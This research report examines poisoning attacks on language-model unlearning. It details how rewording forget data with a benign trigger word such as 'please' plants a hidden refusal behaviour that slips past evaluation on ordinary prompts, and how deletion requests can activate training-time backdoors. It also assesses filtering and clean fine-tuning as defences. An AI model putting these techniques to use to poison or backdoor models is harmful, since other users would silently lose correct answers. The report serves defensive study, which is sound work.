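# Can filtering the forget data or fine-tuning on clean data stop poisoning attacks on machine unlearning?

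## How unlearning requests work and how they can be poisoned

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, called the forget data or forget set, had never been in its training set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", but deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning for large language models, adds two later motives, removing copyrighted text and removing hazardous knowledge such as how to make biological agents.

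Whoever writes an unlearning request influences a model that other people use. A poisoned request contains data that somebody has chosen or altered to harm the resulting model, usually while making the data look ordinary. Two obvious defenses for the model builder, who runs the unlearning, are to check or filter the forget data beforehand and to train the model on clean data afterwards. Whether either helps depends a good deal on how unlearning works.

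### The retraining standard

The surest way to honour a request is to throw the model away and train a new one on everything except the forget data. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the training set and $D_f$ for the forget set. The new model is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$, and the forget data cannot have influenced it, because it never entered the training. Researchers therefore use this model as the reference for every cheaper method. The usual formal definition requires an unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ to satisfy, for every set $R$ of possible model parameters,

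$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] + \delta,$$

together with the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. The probabilities are there because training is random: a different starting point or a different order of examples gives slightly different parameters. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution of models.

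Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the forget data may still get some of that data right, because it can generalise from similar examples that stayed in the training set. By this standard, the builder needs to remove only what the model knew because of the forget data. If the model fails on every forgotten question, the builder may have removed too much.

Retraining is rarely practical. The builder has to keep a full copy of the training data, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (*Unlearn and Burn*, 2024) note that training a modern network again costs too much. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides the alternatives into exact and approximate methods. Exact methods still retrain, but they arrange the data so that less of it has to be used again. Approximate methods adjust the existing model's parameters.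 Most unlearning methods for large language models are approximate.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model equivalent to a retrained one, and that the most common technique changes the model's outputs but leaves its underlying representations largely intact. Much of what researchers call forgetting is therefore closer to suppression, which matters for any defence that trains the model further.

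### The objective, and three ways to fill it in

Most approximate methods for language models are a kind of fine-tuning, that is, further training of an already trained model. They use the forget data and a second collection, the retain data, whose job is to keep the model's other abilities intact. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, write the common objective as

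$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[L_f(y,x,\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[L_r(y,x,\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its answer and $D_r$ for the retain data. The forgetting loss $L_f$ falls as the model becomes less likely to reproduce the forget data, and the retaining loss $L_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain data. $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_r$. The methods below differ mainly in $L_f$.

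**Gradient ascent and gradient difference (GD).** Ordinary training minimises the prediction loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

$$L_f = \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the forgotten answer. Gradient difference adds the ordinary prediction loss on the retain data, so the model trains on that data while unlearning the forget data.

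The flipped loss has no lower bound. It is about −6.9 when the model gives the example a probability of one in a thousand and −13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps falling for as long as training continues. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that under plain gradient ascent, an example the model has already stopped predicting still pushes the parameters at full strength. The model drifts away from its starting point at a steady rate and soon produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

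**Negative preference optimisation (NPO).** Their remedy borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats each forgotten answer as a rejected one. Let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x) / p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the forgotten answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the model before unlearning. Then

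$$L_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the builder picks. This loss cannot drop below zero. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(r^\beta+1)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the weight, which makes the first step identical to gradient ascent. Once the answer has become a hundred times less likely than before, the weight is about 0.02 for $\beta = 1$, and the example has nearly stopped pushing. For $\beta = 0.1$ it is still about 0.77, so a small $\beta$ brings NPO back towards gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple logistic model, that the drift under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, where under gradient ascent it grows in proportion to them. In practice builders add a retaining loss to NPO as well.

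**"I don't know" training (IDK).** This method leaves the old answer alone and teaches a new one. For each forgotten question the builder substitutes a refusal and applies ordinary training:

$$L_f = -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x).$$

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used about a hundred phrasings of the refusal. The formula doesn't include the old answer, whose probability falls only because the refusal replaces it. IDK avoids the divergence of gradient ascent, but Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions unrelated to the forget data.

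All of these methods do some damage even when every unlearning request is honest. The TOFU benchmark contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so experimenters know exactly where a model learned the facts it must forget. When Maini and colleagues used GD to unlearn 5% of the set, answers about the remaining invented authors also got much worse, answers about real authors worsened less, and general knowledge barely changed. So a builder who finds a model somewhat worse after a deletion has no immediate reason to suspect an attack.

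### Who supplies the data and who runs the algorithm

In the service that Ren and colleagues consider, the user supplies the forget data but has no control over the unlearning algorithm. The model builder runs the algorithm, and may process the data beforehand (for example, by filtering it) or the model afterwards (by fine-tuning it on clean data). The builder then releases the updated model to everybody, so a poisoned request mostly harms other users, who never see it.

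Users who request unlearning have more influence than it seems, because they write one of the two datasets in the objective, and every sentence in it affects the update. Liu and colleagues add that the same person may also contribute training data and query the finished model. Someone who contributes training data could prepare an attack long before sending a deletion request.

The builder can't refuse every request that looks odd, because many are legally binding. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires that the provider not refuse a legitimate request. It also notes that the standard verification after unlearning checks only the items in the request. If the model has forgotten those, the verification succeeds, even if something else has broken. So a protection fails if it lets the harm through, but also if it prevents the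 harm by blocking or undoing a deletion that the builder owed to someone.

Some designs give attackers less opportunity by taking less input from the user. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, a 2026 paper, the user names only the person or thing to forget, and the provider works out the forget data. Most experiments on poisoned requests instead assume that the user's file goes into the algorithm. These are laboratory experiments, and in 2024 Huang and colleagues rated the immediate risk as low because hardly anyone had yet deployed unlearning widely.

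### Three meanings of "looks normal"

Researchers mean different things when they say that the malicious forget data in these attacks looks normal, and a check that catches one kind of malicious data may be useless against another.

**Natural text with shifted word frequencies.** Every sentence in the request is ordinary, grammatical English about the thing to forget, but the attacker has changed how often certain common words appear across the file. Ren and colleagues built their Stealthy Attack this way, tying the model's unlearned behaviour to an everyday word such as "please" (a benign trigger). Any check that judges examples one at a time could fail, including review by a human reader. High-loss filtering could also fail because it removes the submitted examples that the model predicts worst, on the guess that these are the altered ones, and a polite question is hardly less predictable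 than a blunt one. A word count over the whole file might reveal more if the builder had an honest file to compare it with. An exact comparison with the training records would flag the reworded sentences, but it would also flag an honest user's description of the material in their own words.

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' work takes real training images, changes their pixels by amounts too small to see, and submits the altered copies for unlearning. A membership check, which tests whether submitted data was really in the training set, could in principle catch these copies because they differ from the stored files. But an honest user may submit a photograph that some program has compressed and saved again, and that copy also differs from the original. A strict check rejects such honest requests, while one loose enough to accept them may also accept the attacker's copies.

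**Some attackers request the deletion of genuine, unaltered records.** They only choose which ones to delete. These requests pass even the strictest membership check because the records belong in the training set, and a filter for altered examples has nothing to find. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, use such requests to switch on a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular trigger) planted during training. They believe, but do not prove, that no defence can fully prevent an attack that leaves the forget set clean. Their attacker still has to get poisoned examples past the checks on the original training data. The attack by Li and colleagues needs no such preparation. The attacker requests the deletion of permitted items whose internal representations overlap with those of the real target, so deleting them harms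 the target too. To detect requests of this kind, the builder would have to examine what the deletion does to the model, since the submitted data contains no sign of the attack.

Unlearning is also studied as a way to repair models trained on poisoned data. A builder who discovers that somebody corrupted the training data puts the corrupted examples it has found into the forget set and unlearns them. Triantafillou and colleagues class this as a separate problem from honouring deletion requests. A deletion request asks the builder to undo the effect of a particular record, whereas removing a backdoor means removing the whole behaviour, including the part that came from poisoned examples nobody has found. Methods made for deletion requests can fail badly at removing backdoors. The builder also assembles the forget set in a clean-up, while the attacker supplies it in a poisoned request, so good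 results in removing backdoors are little evidence of safety against malicious requests.

### Reading the scores

For language models the main measure is ROUGE-L recall, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a single question as

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y,\, f(x))}{|y|},$$

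where $y$ is the reference answer, $|y|$ its length and $f(x)$ the model's output. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence: the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

One reference answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If the model answers "Carmen Montenegro writes mostly in the genre of Romance," it is wrong but scores 0.7, because seven of the reference answer's ten words match in order (Carmen, Montenegro, writes, in, the, genre, of). The reply "Historical Fiction" is right but scores 0.2, and "I don't know" scores 0. The measure tracks correctness reasonably well when averaged over many questions, but a single score can be high for a wrong answer or low for a right one.

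The forget score measures how much of the forget data the model still reproduces, so lower is better. On other questions, higher scores are better, and Ren and colleagues measure two of them. Clean utility is the score on ordinary prompts, and benign-trigger utility is the score on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger word. A successful attack of the kind they study lowers benign-trigger utility but leaves clean utility roughly unchanged, so a builder who tests only prompts without the trigger will miss it.

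Zero is also the wrong target for a forget score. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about TOFU's fictional authors before Maini and colleagues trained it on them, presumably because the answers repeat the wording of the questions and follow predictable patterns. After the training it scored 0.98. A forget score of around 0.3 is therefore compatible with not knowing the answers, while a score near zero suggests that the model has lost even the ordinary words of an answer. In a run without an attack, Ren and colleagues found that GD lowered a newer Llama model's score from 0.99 to 0.005.

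Experiments on image classifiers with backdoors measure attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to add the trigger to clean test images from the other classes and count how many the model assigns to the chosen class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's class is "airplane". The experimenter leaves out the 100 airplane images, which a model without a backdoor would label "airplane" anyway, and adds the trigger to the other 900. If the model labels 855 of them "airplane", the attack success rate is 95%. If it mislabels only 18 that way, the rate is 2%, which may be ordinary error. When a deletion is meant to activate the backdoor, the experimenter needs to measure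 the rate both before and after the deletion.

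## An attack that uses ordinary words in a forgetting request

Ren and colleagues presented the Stealthy Attack at NeurIPS 2025. The attacker rewords some of the forget data so that an everyday word such as "please" appears more often. If the attack works, the updated model answers incorrectly or with "I don't know" when another user's question contains that word, whatever its topic.

### How "please" becomes a signal to forget

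In an example from Ren and colleagues, a developer has made a model unlearn an invented book, *Watermelon on the Moon*. A user then asks in a single prompt where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*. The model should answer only the first question, but it answers neither. It has learned to respond as if it doesn't know the answer when the title appears, and this effect spreads to the rest of the prompt.

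Other words in the forget data can do the same thing as the title. Under gradient ascent, the forgetting loss is the log-probability of the forgotten answer, which is a sum over the answer's tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes):

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Every term depends on the whole prompt $x$, so training can lower the sum by changing how the model responds to any part of $x$. If a question in the forget data uses "please" when asking who wrote the book, both "please" and the title are part of $x$, and the formula does not distinguish the title, which is the target, from "please", which is filler. When the forget data is running text with no questions and answers, the loss covers every token in the file.

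The retaining loss could correct this, but only if the retain data contains the same word. If "please" appears in as many retain questions as forget questions, it doesn't help the model tell them apart. But if the word is common in the forget data and rare in the retain data, it is a good predictor of which behaviour the training rewards. The attacker creates that imbalance on purpose, and a builder who doesn't know which word the attacker picked has little reason to correct it. Ren and colleagues also point out that the objective trains the model to act ignorant when a signal is present and to answer normally when none is, but includes no examples of questions that contain a signal and should still be answered.

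Some of the evidence for this account predates the attack. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, divided the TOFU questions into three parts. They trained models on two parts, unlearned one of those with GD or NPO, and kept the third unseen by the models. After unlearning, the models' internal representations of the unlearned questions were far from those of both other groups. If unlearning had removed the data, they should have resembled those of the never-seen questions. The models still distinguished the unlearned questions and had learned to treat them differently. When the researchers attached an unlearned question to an ordinary one, the representation of the whole prompt moved into the same distant region and the answers to the ordinary questions scored worse. The plots of these regions are two-dimensional projections,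 so I would not rely on the exact distances, but the drop in scores doesn't depend on them.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found the effect with a single word that nobody had planted. They made models unlearn hazardous material on biology and computer security, then replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget data. Accuracy was about 23% lower than the original model's on average for methods that scramble the model's internal representations, and about 43% lower for NPO and related methods. Dang and colleagues describe unlearning as a kind of accidental backdoor training, with words from the forget data as the triggers.

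This effect doesn't always occur, though. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for prompts that mix forgotten and retained material, a TOFU model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent had a ROUGE-L score of 0.586 on retained questions alone and 0.384 when a forgotten question came with them. But randomly inserting forgotten TOFU material into multiple-choice questions did not lower accuracy, which went from about 0.46 to about 0.50. Whether a word in the forget data disrupts other answers therefore depends on the unlearning method, the forget data and the kind of test. An attacker raises the word's frequency to make the disruption more dependable.

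### The experiment on TOFU

Ren and colleagues used two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral v0.3 with 7 billion. They trained each on all of TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned 5% or 10% of the data (10 or 20 authors) using GD, NPO or IDK. To poison a request, they reworded each question politely with probability 0.33, which comes to roughly 130 of the 400 questions in the larger request. The inserted words made up 2.13% of the tokens.

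They also ran every combination with the unaltered forget data. These controls separate the attack's harm from the damage that unlearning does without an attack. For example, LLaMA's clean utility fell from 0.940 to 0.702 when GD unlearned 10% of TOFU with no attack.

The utility scores below are ROUGE-L recall, averaged over five random seeds and over questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Each cell gives the score after an honest request, followed by the score after a poisoned one. The last column is the standard deviation of the poisoned benign-trigger score across the seeds.

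| Model | Method | Share forgotten | Clean utility | Benign-trigger utility | Std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | GD | 5% | 0.706 → 0.708 | 0.662 → 0.236 | 0.270 |
| LLaMA | GD | 10% | 0.702 → 0.752 | 0.683 → 0.160 | 0.188 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 5% | 0.747 → 0.777 | 0.741 → 0.552 | 0.056 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 10% | 0.734 → 0.765 | 0.732 → 0.217 | 0.198 |
| LLaMA | IDK | 5% | 0.664 → 0.654 | 0.649 → 0.354 | 0.115 |
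| LLaMA | IDK | 10% | 0.549 → 0.574 | 0.496 → 0.164 | 0.030 |
| Mistral | GD | 5% | 0.472 → 0.443 | 0.462 → 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Mistral | GD | 10% | 0.426 → 0.378 | 0.405 → 0.056 | 0.060 |
| Mistral | NPO | 5% | 0.568 → 0.566 | 0.551 → 0.243 | 0.154 |
| Mistral | NPO | 10% | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.556 → 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Mistral | IDK | 5% | 0.511 → 0.540 | 0.469 → 0.193 | 0.102 |
| Mistral | IDK | 10% | 0.499 → 0.515 | 0.437 → 0.192 | 0.041 |

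The attack lowered benign-trigger utility in all twelve cases. Under GD with 10% forgotten, LLaMA's fell from 0.683 to 0.160. Under NPO, Mistral's fell from 0.556 to 0.012, so it had practically stopped answering questions containing "please". Clean utility hardly changed, and in several cases it was slightly higher after the poisoned request than after the unpoisoned one.

Without the attack, the word "please" does almost no harm. It lowered LLaMA's score by 0.014 points before unlearning and by 0.019 points after GD with an unpoisoned request on 10% of the data. After the poisoned request, it lowered the score by 0.592 points. Rewording about a third of the forget questions accounts for nearly all of that drop.

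Larger requests usually did more damage. On LLaMA with NPO, the drop relative to the control was 0.189 when the request covered 5% of the data and 0.515 when it covered 10%. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because a larger forget set means more training steps in each pass through the data. They also tracked the scores during training and found that the models began to react to the forget data and to the benign trigger at about the same time, between steps 10 and 20. So the builder can't stop training after the model has forgotten the data but before the damage starts.

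The attack is more reliable in some settings than in others. For LLaMA under GD with 5% forgotten, the poisoned score has a mean of 0.236 and a standard deviation of 0.270 over five runs. Because scores can't go below zero, at least one run must have scored about 0.48 or higher, so the attack did much less harm in that run. The average effect is still clear, because the drop of 0.426 is several times the uncertainty of the five-run mean, but a single attempt at this setting could do much less harm than the average. For Mistral under NPO with 10% forgotten, the standard deviation is 0.018, and the attack worked every time.

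### Real people, and a lighter kind of fine-tuning

TOFU is artificial because the experimenters teach the model its facts shortly before asking it to forget them. *RWKU* (2024) is a benchmark about 200 real famous people whom models already know from their original training. Its forget data is ordinary prose, so Ren and colleagues left out IDK, which needs questions and answers, and chose "then" as the benign trigger. The inserted words made up only 1.12% of the tokens. In each run, they unlearned one celebrity, used text about a second as retain data and measured utility on a third. They averaged the results over five such sets.

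The drops were smaller here. Benign-trigger utility on LLaMA fell from 0.607 to 0.415 under GD and from 0.450 to 0.382 under NPO. On Mistral it fell from 0.589 to 0.289 under GD and from 0.536 to 0.392 under NPO. Clean utility fell by about 0.05 in three of the four cases and rose slightly in the other, so the attack was also a little less selective. The trigger word was different and about half as dense, GD ran with a much smaller learning rate than on TOFU, and the knowledge was older and presumably better established. Any of these differences could explain the weaker effect, and the experiment didn't test them separately. The results do show that the attack isn't limited to newly taught facts about invented people.

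The attack still lowered utility when unlearning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that restricts the update by freezing most of a model's parameters and training only a small number. Ren and colleagues tested this on 10% of TOFU, without naming the model. With GD, benign-trigger utility fell from 0.737 after an honest request to 0.093 after a poisoned one. With NPO it fell from 0.723 to 0.345, and with IDK from 0.655 to 0.379.

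Under the attack, the unlearned model did worse on harmless questions containing the polite trigger than on the material the user had asked to delete. The LoRA model unlearned with GD scored 0.093 on the triggered questions and 0.354 on the forget questions. With NPO the gap was smaller, at 0.345 and 0.401. The GD attack was less stealthy, however, because clean utility also fell from 0.728 to 0.546. A builder who knew how much utility is normally lost in an honest deletion might have noticed that drop.

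### Is the knowledge gone, or only the answer?

ROUGE-L recall measures what the model writes. Maini and colleagues also defined a probability metric for TOFU, which measures how likely the model finds an answer that the experimenter supplies. For the invented authors it is

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the correct answer and $|a|$ its length in tokens. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

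The two metrics give very different results for IDK. With 10% of TOFU forgotten, the attack cut LLaMA's benign-trigger utility (its ability to answer polite questions) by two thirds when measured by ROUGE-L, from 0.496 to 0.164, but by only about a twentieth when measured by probability, from 0.594 to 0.561.

Both can be true because the two metrics are computed differently. For ROUGE-L, the model writes its own answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. Suppose the correct answer has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. It writes the answer correctly and scores well on both metrics. Now suppose the attack changes only the first step, so that "I" has a probability of 0.6 and the correct first token has 0.3. The model writes "I don't know" and its ROUGE-L score is zero. For the probability metric, the experimenter supplies the correct first token, so the other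 29 keep their probability of 0.9 and the score falls only from 0.90 to about 0.87. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) makes the same point about refusal training, where a different first token keeps the model from reaching the rest of the original answer.

So under IDK, the poisoned request seems to teach the model to start a refusal when a prompt contains "please", while leaving most of its underlying knowledge intact. The best evidence comes from the remaining invented authors, where the probability score fell only from 0.855 to 0.800. The figures for real authors and world facts are weaker evidence because their metric divides the probability of the right answer by the combined probability of all the options. If the attack reduced every option's probability by the same proportion, this score would not change.

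The material that the user asked to delete shows the same split. After an honest IDK run on 10% of TOFU, LLaMA's ROUGE-L score on the forgotten answers was 0.023, but its probability score on them was 0.534. The model had stopped producing the answers but still assigned them fairly high probability. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using honest requests, that refusal training tends to build a "superficial lexical mapping" from certain patterns in the prompt to the words "I don't know". One model they tested refused many questions about hazardous biology but still picked the right option in multiple-choice questions on the subject. If surface patterns trigger the refusals, it isn't surprising that "please" can become one of those patterns.

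GD and NPO instead directly lower the probability of the forgotten answer's tokens, and *ReLearn* (2025) describes how this can scatter the probability over random tokens. The probability metric therefore falls along with ROUGE-L. For LLaMA under NPO with 10% forgotten, the probability score for polite questions about the remaining invented authors dropped from 0.723 to 0.064.

Even that doesn't prove the model lost the knowledge. A third metric, the truth ratio, compares a paraphrase of the right answer with several wrong answers of the same form. In the version Ren and colleagues report, a higher value means a stronger preference for the right answer. In the same NPO runs it fell from 0.968 to 0.826 for the invented authors, so the model still mostly preferred the right answer even though it had become very unlikely to state it. For world facts it fell much further, from 0.756 to 0.389.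 *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found more generally that unlearned models' hidden representations keep the knowledge that their outputs suppress. I think the damage under IDK is mostly suppression, while under GD and NPO it is suppression plus some real disruption. These metrics can't separate the two.

Whether the model's knowledge is suppressed or lost, a user who asks a polite question still gets no answer. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to undo the damage with clean fine-tuning, because suppressed knowledge should be easier to restore. But the deleted material is suppressed too, so the same fine-tuning could also restore it.

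### Why a test on ordinary prompts misses the damage

After processing a request, a builder would check whether the model has forgotten the requested data and whether it still works. Poisoned requests pass the first check about as well as honest ones. On LLaMA with 10% forgotten, the forget score with GD was 0.005 after an honest request and 0.008 after a poisoned one. With NPO, the scores were 0.199 and 0.225. The second check usually uses ordinary questions, so it measures clean utility.

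A few polite questions in the test set would do little to reveal the damage. If 2% of the test questions contained "please", LLaMA under GD with 10% forgotten would average $0.98 \times 0.752 + 0.02 \times 0.160 \approx 0.74$ after the poisoned request, compared with about 0.70 after an honest one. The damaged model would score at least as high as the undamaged one until about 9% of the test questions contained the trigger. In practice, the damage is even harder to detect because the honest version of the request doesn't exist, so the builder can compare the result only with the model before unlearning.

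Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% tested models with one set of questions about what to forget and a separate set about what to keep. They showed that small, harmless changes to these questions, especially changes that combine the two sets, can expose damage that the original benchmarks miss. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new test questions, some close to the unlearned content and some further from it. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the questions that the original model could answer, a problem that standard benchmarks had not shown. Because the researchers were searching for failures, this figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet one.

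A paired test would be much more sensitive. The builder asks each question with and without an added common word and compares the scores. For LLaMA under GD, the scores would be 0.752 without the word and 0.160 with it, an obvious gap. But the builder has to try the attacker's word, and the attacker has a great many to choose from. A gap also doesn't prove an attack. In the LoRA runs with IDK, the model scored 0.814 on plain questions after an honest request, and 0.655 on the same kind of questions with the trigger word added.

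## Filtering suspicious samples and fine-tuning on clean data: the direct test

Ren and colleagues tested both defences against their own attack, using the larger TOFU deletion request of 400 questions, about a third of which the attacker had politely reworded. Both defences come from research on data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data instead of a deletion request. They conclude that such defences are "ineffective in unlearning". That is about right for high-loss filtering, but clean fine-tuning helped in some settings and did nothing in others.

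The scores below are ROUGE-L recall, averaged over the three unlearning methods (GD, NPO and IDK). Ren and colleagues published the averages for the defended runs. The averages for the undefended runs were calculated for this report from their separate results for each method.

| Model | Run | Forget score | Clean utility | Benign-trigger utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Honest request, no defence | 0.076 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
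| LLaMA | Poisoned, no defence | 0.087 | 0.697 | 0.180 |
| LLaMA | Poisoned, high-loss filtering | 0.124 | 0.676 | 0.336 |
| LLaMA | Poisoned, clean fine-tuning | 0.343 | 0.776 | 0.537 |
| Mistral | Honest request, no defence | 0.017 | 0.499 | 0.466 |
| Mistral | Poisoned, no defence | 0.032 | 0.492 | 0.087 |
| Mistral | Poisoned, high-loss filtering | 0.072 | 0.508 | 0.181 |
| Mistral | Poisoned, clean fine-tuning | 0.304 | 0.553 | 0.213 |

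On LLaMA, the attack reduced benign-trigger utility by 0.457 points. The filter restored about a third of that loss, and fine-tuning restored almost four fifths. On Mistral, the attack reduced utility by 0.379 points. The filter restored a quarter of that loss, and fine-tuning restored a third.

These averages hide a lot, because the three unlearning methods responded very differently. Here is benign-trigger utility for each:

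| Model | Method | Honest request | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, filtered | Poisoned, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | GD | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.308 | 0.658 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.418 | 0.221 |
| LLaMA | IDK | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.282 | 0.731 |
| Mistral | GD | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.224 | 0.192 |
| Mistral | NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Mistral | IDK | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.444 |

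### Sorting the request by loss

In high-loss filtering, the builder ranks the submitted examples by the model's prediction loss, drops those with the highest loss and unlearns the rest. This makes sense against an attacker who pairs questions with wrong answers, because a model that has learned the right answer gives the wrong one a low probability and therefore a high loss.

The Stealthy Attack doesn't change the answers, so loss does little to help the filter identify poisoned samples. Before any unlearning, adding "please" to questions about the invented authors the model is meant to remember lowered LLaMA's score from 0.992 to 0.977 and Mistral's from 0.999 to 0.993.

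Ren and colleagues set the filter to drop 33% of the examples, the same share that the attacker reworded. This favours the defence, since a real builder wouldn't know that share. At this setting, a perfect filter would remove nearly every reworded question and almost nothing else.

If the filter ignores rewording, it shortens the builder's request without changing the proportion of poison much. The attacker has reworded 132 of the 400 questions, and the filter drops 132 examples. About 44 of those will be reworded, because a third of the whole file is. That leaves about 88 reworded questions among the remaining 268, which is still 33%, though chance could move the share to about 30% or 36%.

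More generally, if the attacker rewords a share $p$ of the examples, the filter drops a share $q$ of the file, and it catches a share $c$ of the reworded examples, then

$$\text{reworded share after filtering} = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-q}.$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.33, a filter that catches 60% of the reworded questions still leaves 20% of the remaining file reworded. Ren and colleagues tested the attack at only one rewording rate, so it isn't clear how much harm a 20% rate would do.

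The real filter may have been somewhat better than chance at dropping the reworded questions. The model was trained on the original wording of each question but never on the polite version, so its loss could be a little higher on the reworded ones. The preprint doesn't give the number of reworded questions among the dropped examples, which would show whether the filter beat chance.

Benign-trigger utility did rise after filtering, from 0.180 to 0.336 on LLaMA and from 0.087 to 0.181 on Mistral. The shorter request could explain nearly all of this increase. Ren and colleagues ran unlearning for ten passes over the forget data, so dropping a third of the examples also drops about a third of the training steps, and they had already seen that shorter requests do less damage. After their unfiltered 5% request, which had 200 questions reworded at the same rate, benign-trigger utility averaged 0.381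 on LLaMA and 0.206 on Mistral across the three methods.

Linear interpolation between the 200-question and 400-question results gives about 0.31 for LLaMA and 0.17 for Mistral at 268 questions, the size of the filtered request. Both are close to the filtered runs' actual scores. The estimates are also reasonably close for NPO and IDK individually, while GD did better than predicted on both models. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the filter's choice of examples had little effect beyond making the request smaller. Ren and colleagues could have tested this directly, with little extra work, by dropping 132 examples at random, but they did not.

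Some of the filter's gains could also be noise. The preprint doesn't report how much the defended runs varied. If they varied across five seeds as much as the undefended ones did, the gains on LLaMA with GD (0.148) and NPO (0.201) are less than two standard errors. The smaller gain with IDK (0.118) is less likely to be noise, because the undefended IDK runs varied much less.

Filtering also has a drawback for honest users, because it drops examples they asked the builder to delete, and the unlearning never acts on those examples directly. In this experiment the forget score rose only slightly, to 0.124 on LLaMA and 0.072 on Mistral, presumably because each author has 20 questions and the 13 or so that remain are enough to suppress most answers about that author. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* that unlearning with incomplete, rewritten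 or watermarked forget data still worked as long as the core meaning survived. Unlearning after filtering might work less well on a request to delete 400 unrelated records, since forgetting one record would do little to suppress another.

Wang and colleagues take their result as a sign that unlearning follows "deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns". This is compatible with an attack that works through the word "please", because they studied whether the model forgets what it should, and poisoned requests also achieve that. A model can forget the right author and still respond badly to a common word in another user's question.

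A high-loss filter looks better suited to requests that include material the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that forget data which doesn't match what the model has memorised can destabilise unlearning and lower overall performance, even when the request isn't malicious. Unlearned material would tend to have a high loss, so the filter should remove much of it. The TOFU experiment couldn't show this benefit, because the model had learned every example before the request arrived.

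### What fine-tuning repaired

To test clean fine-tuning, Ren and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on a separate synthetic dataset of fake books and authors. This relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old behaviour when it trains on new data. The link between "please" and ignorance may fade if the new data doesn't reinforce it.

Fine-tuning on clean data seems to have removed almost all of the attack's effect on LLaMA with IDK. Benign-trigger utility rose from 0.164 to 0.731, well above the 0.496 measured after an honest unlearning request. With GD it rose from 0.160 to 0.658, just below the honest figure of 0.683. With NPO it barely changed, going from 0.217 to 0.221. On Mistral, fine-tuning restored utility to the honest level with IDK but closed less than half the gap with GD. With NPO, utility fell from 0.012 to 0.002.

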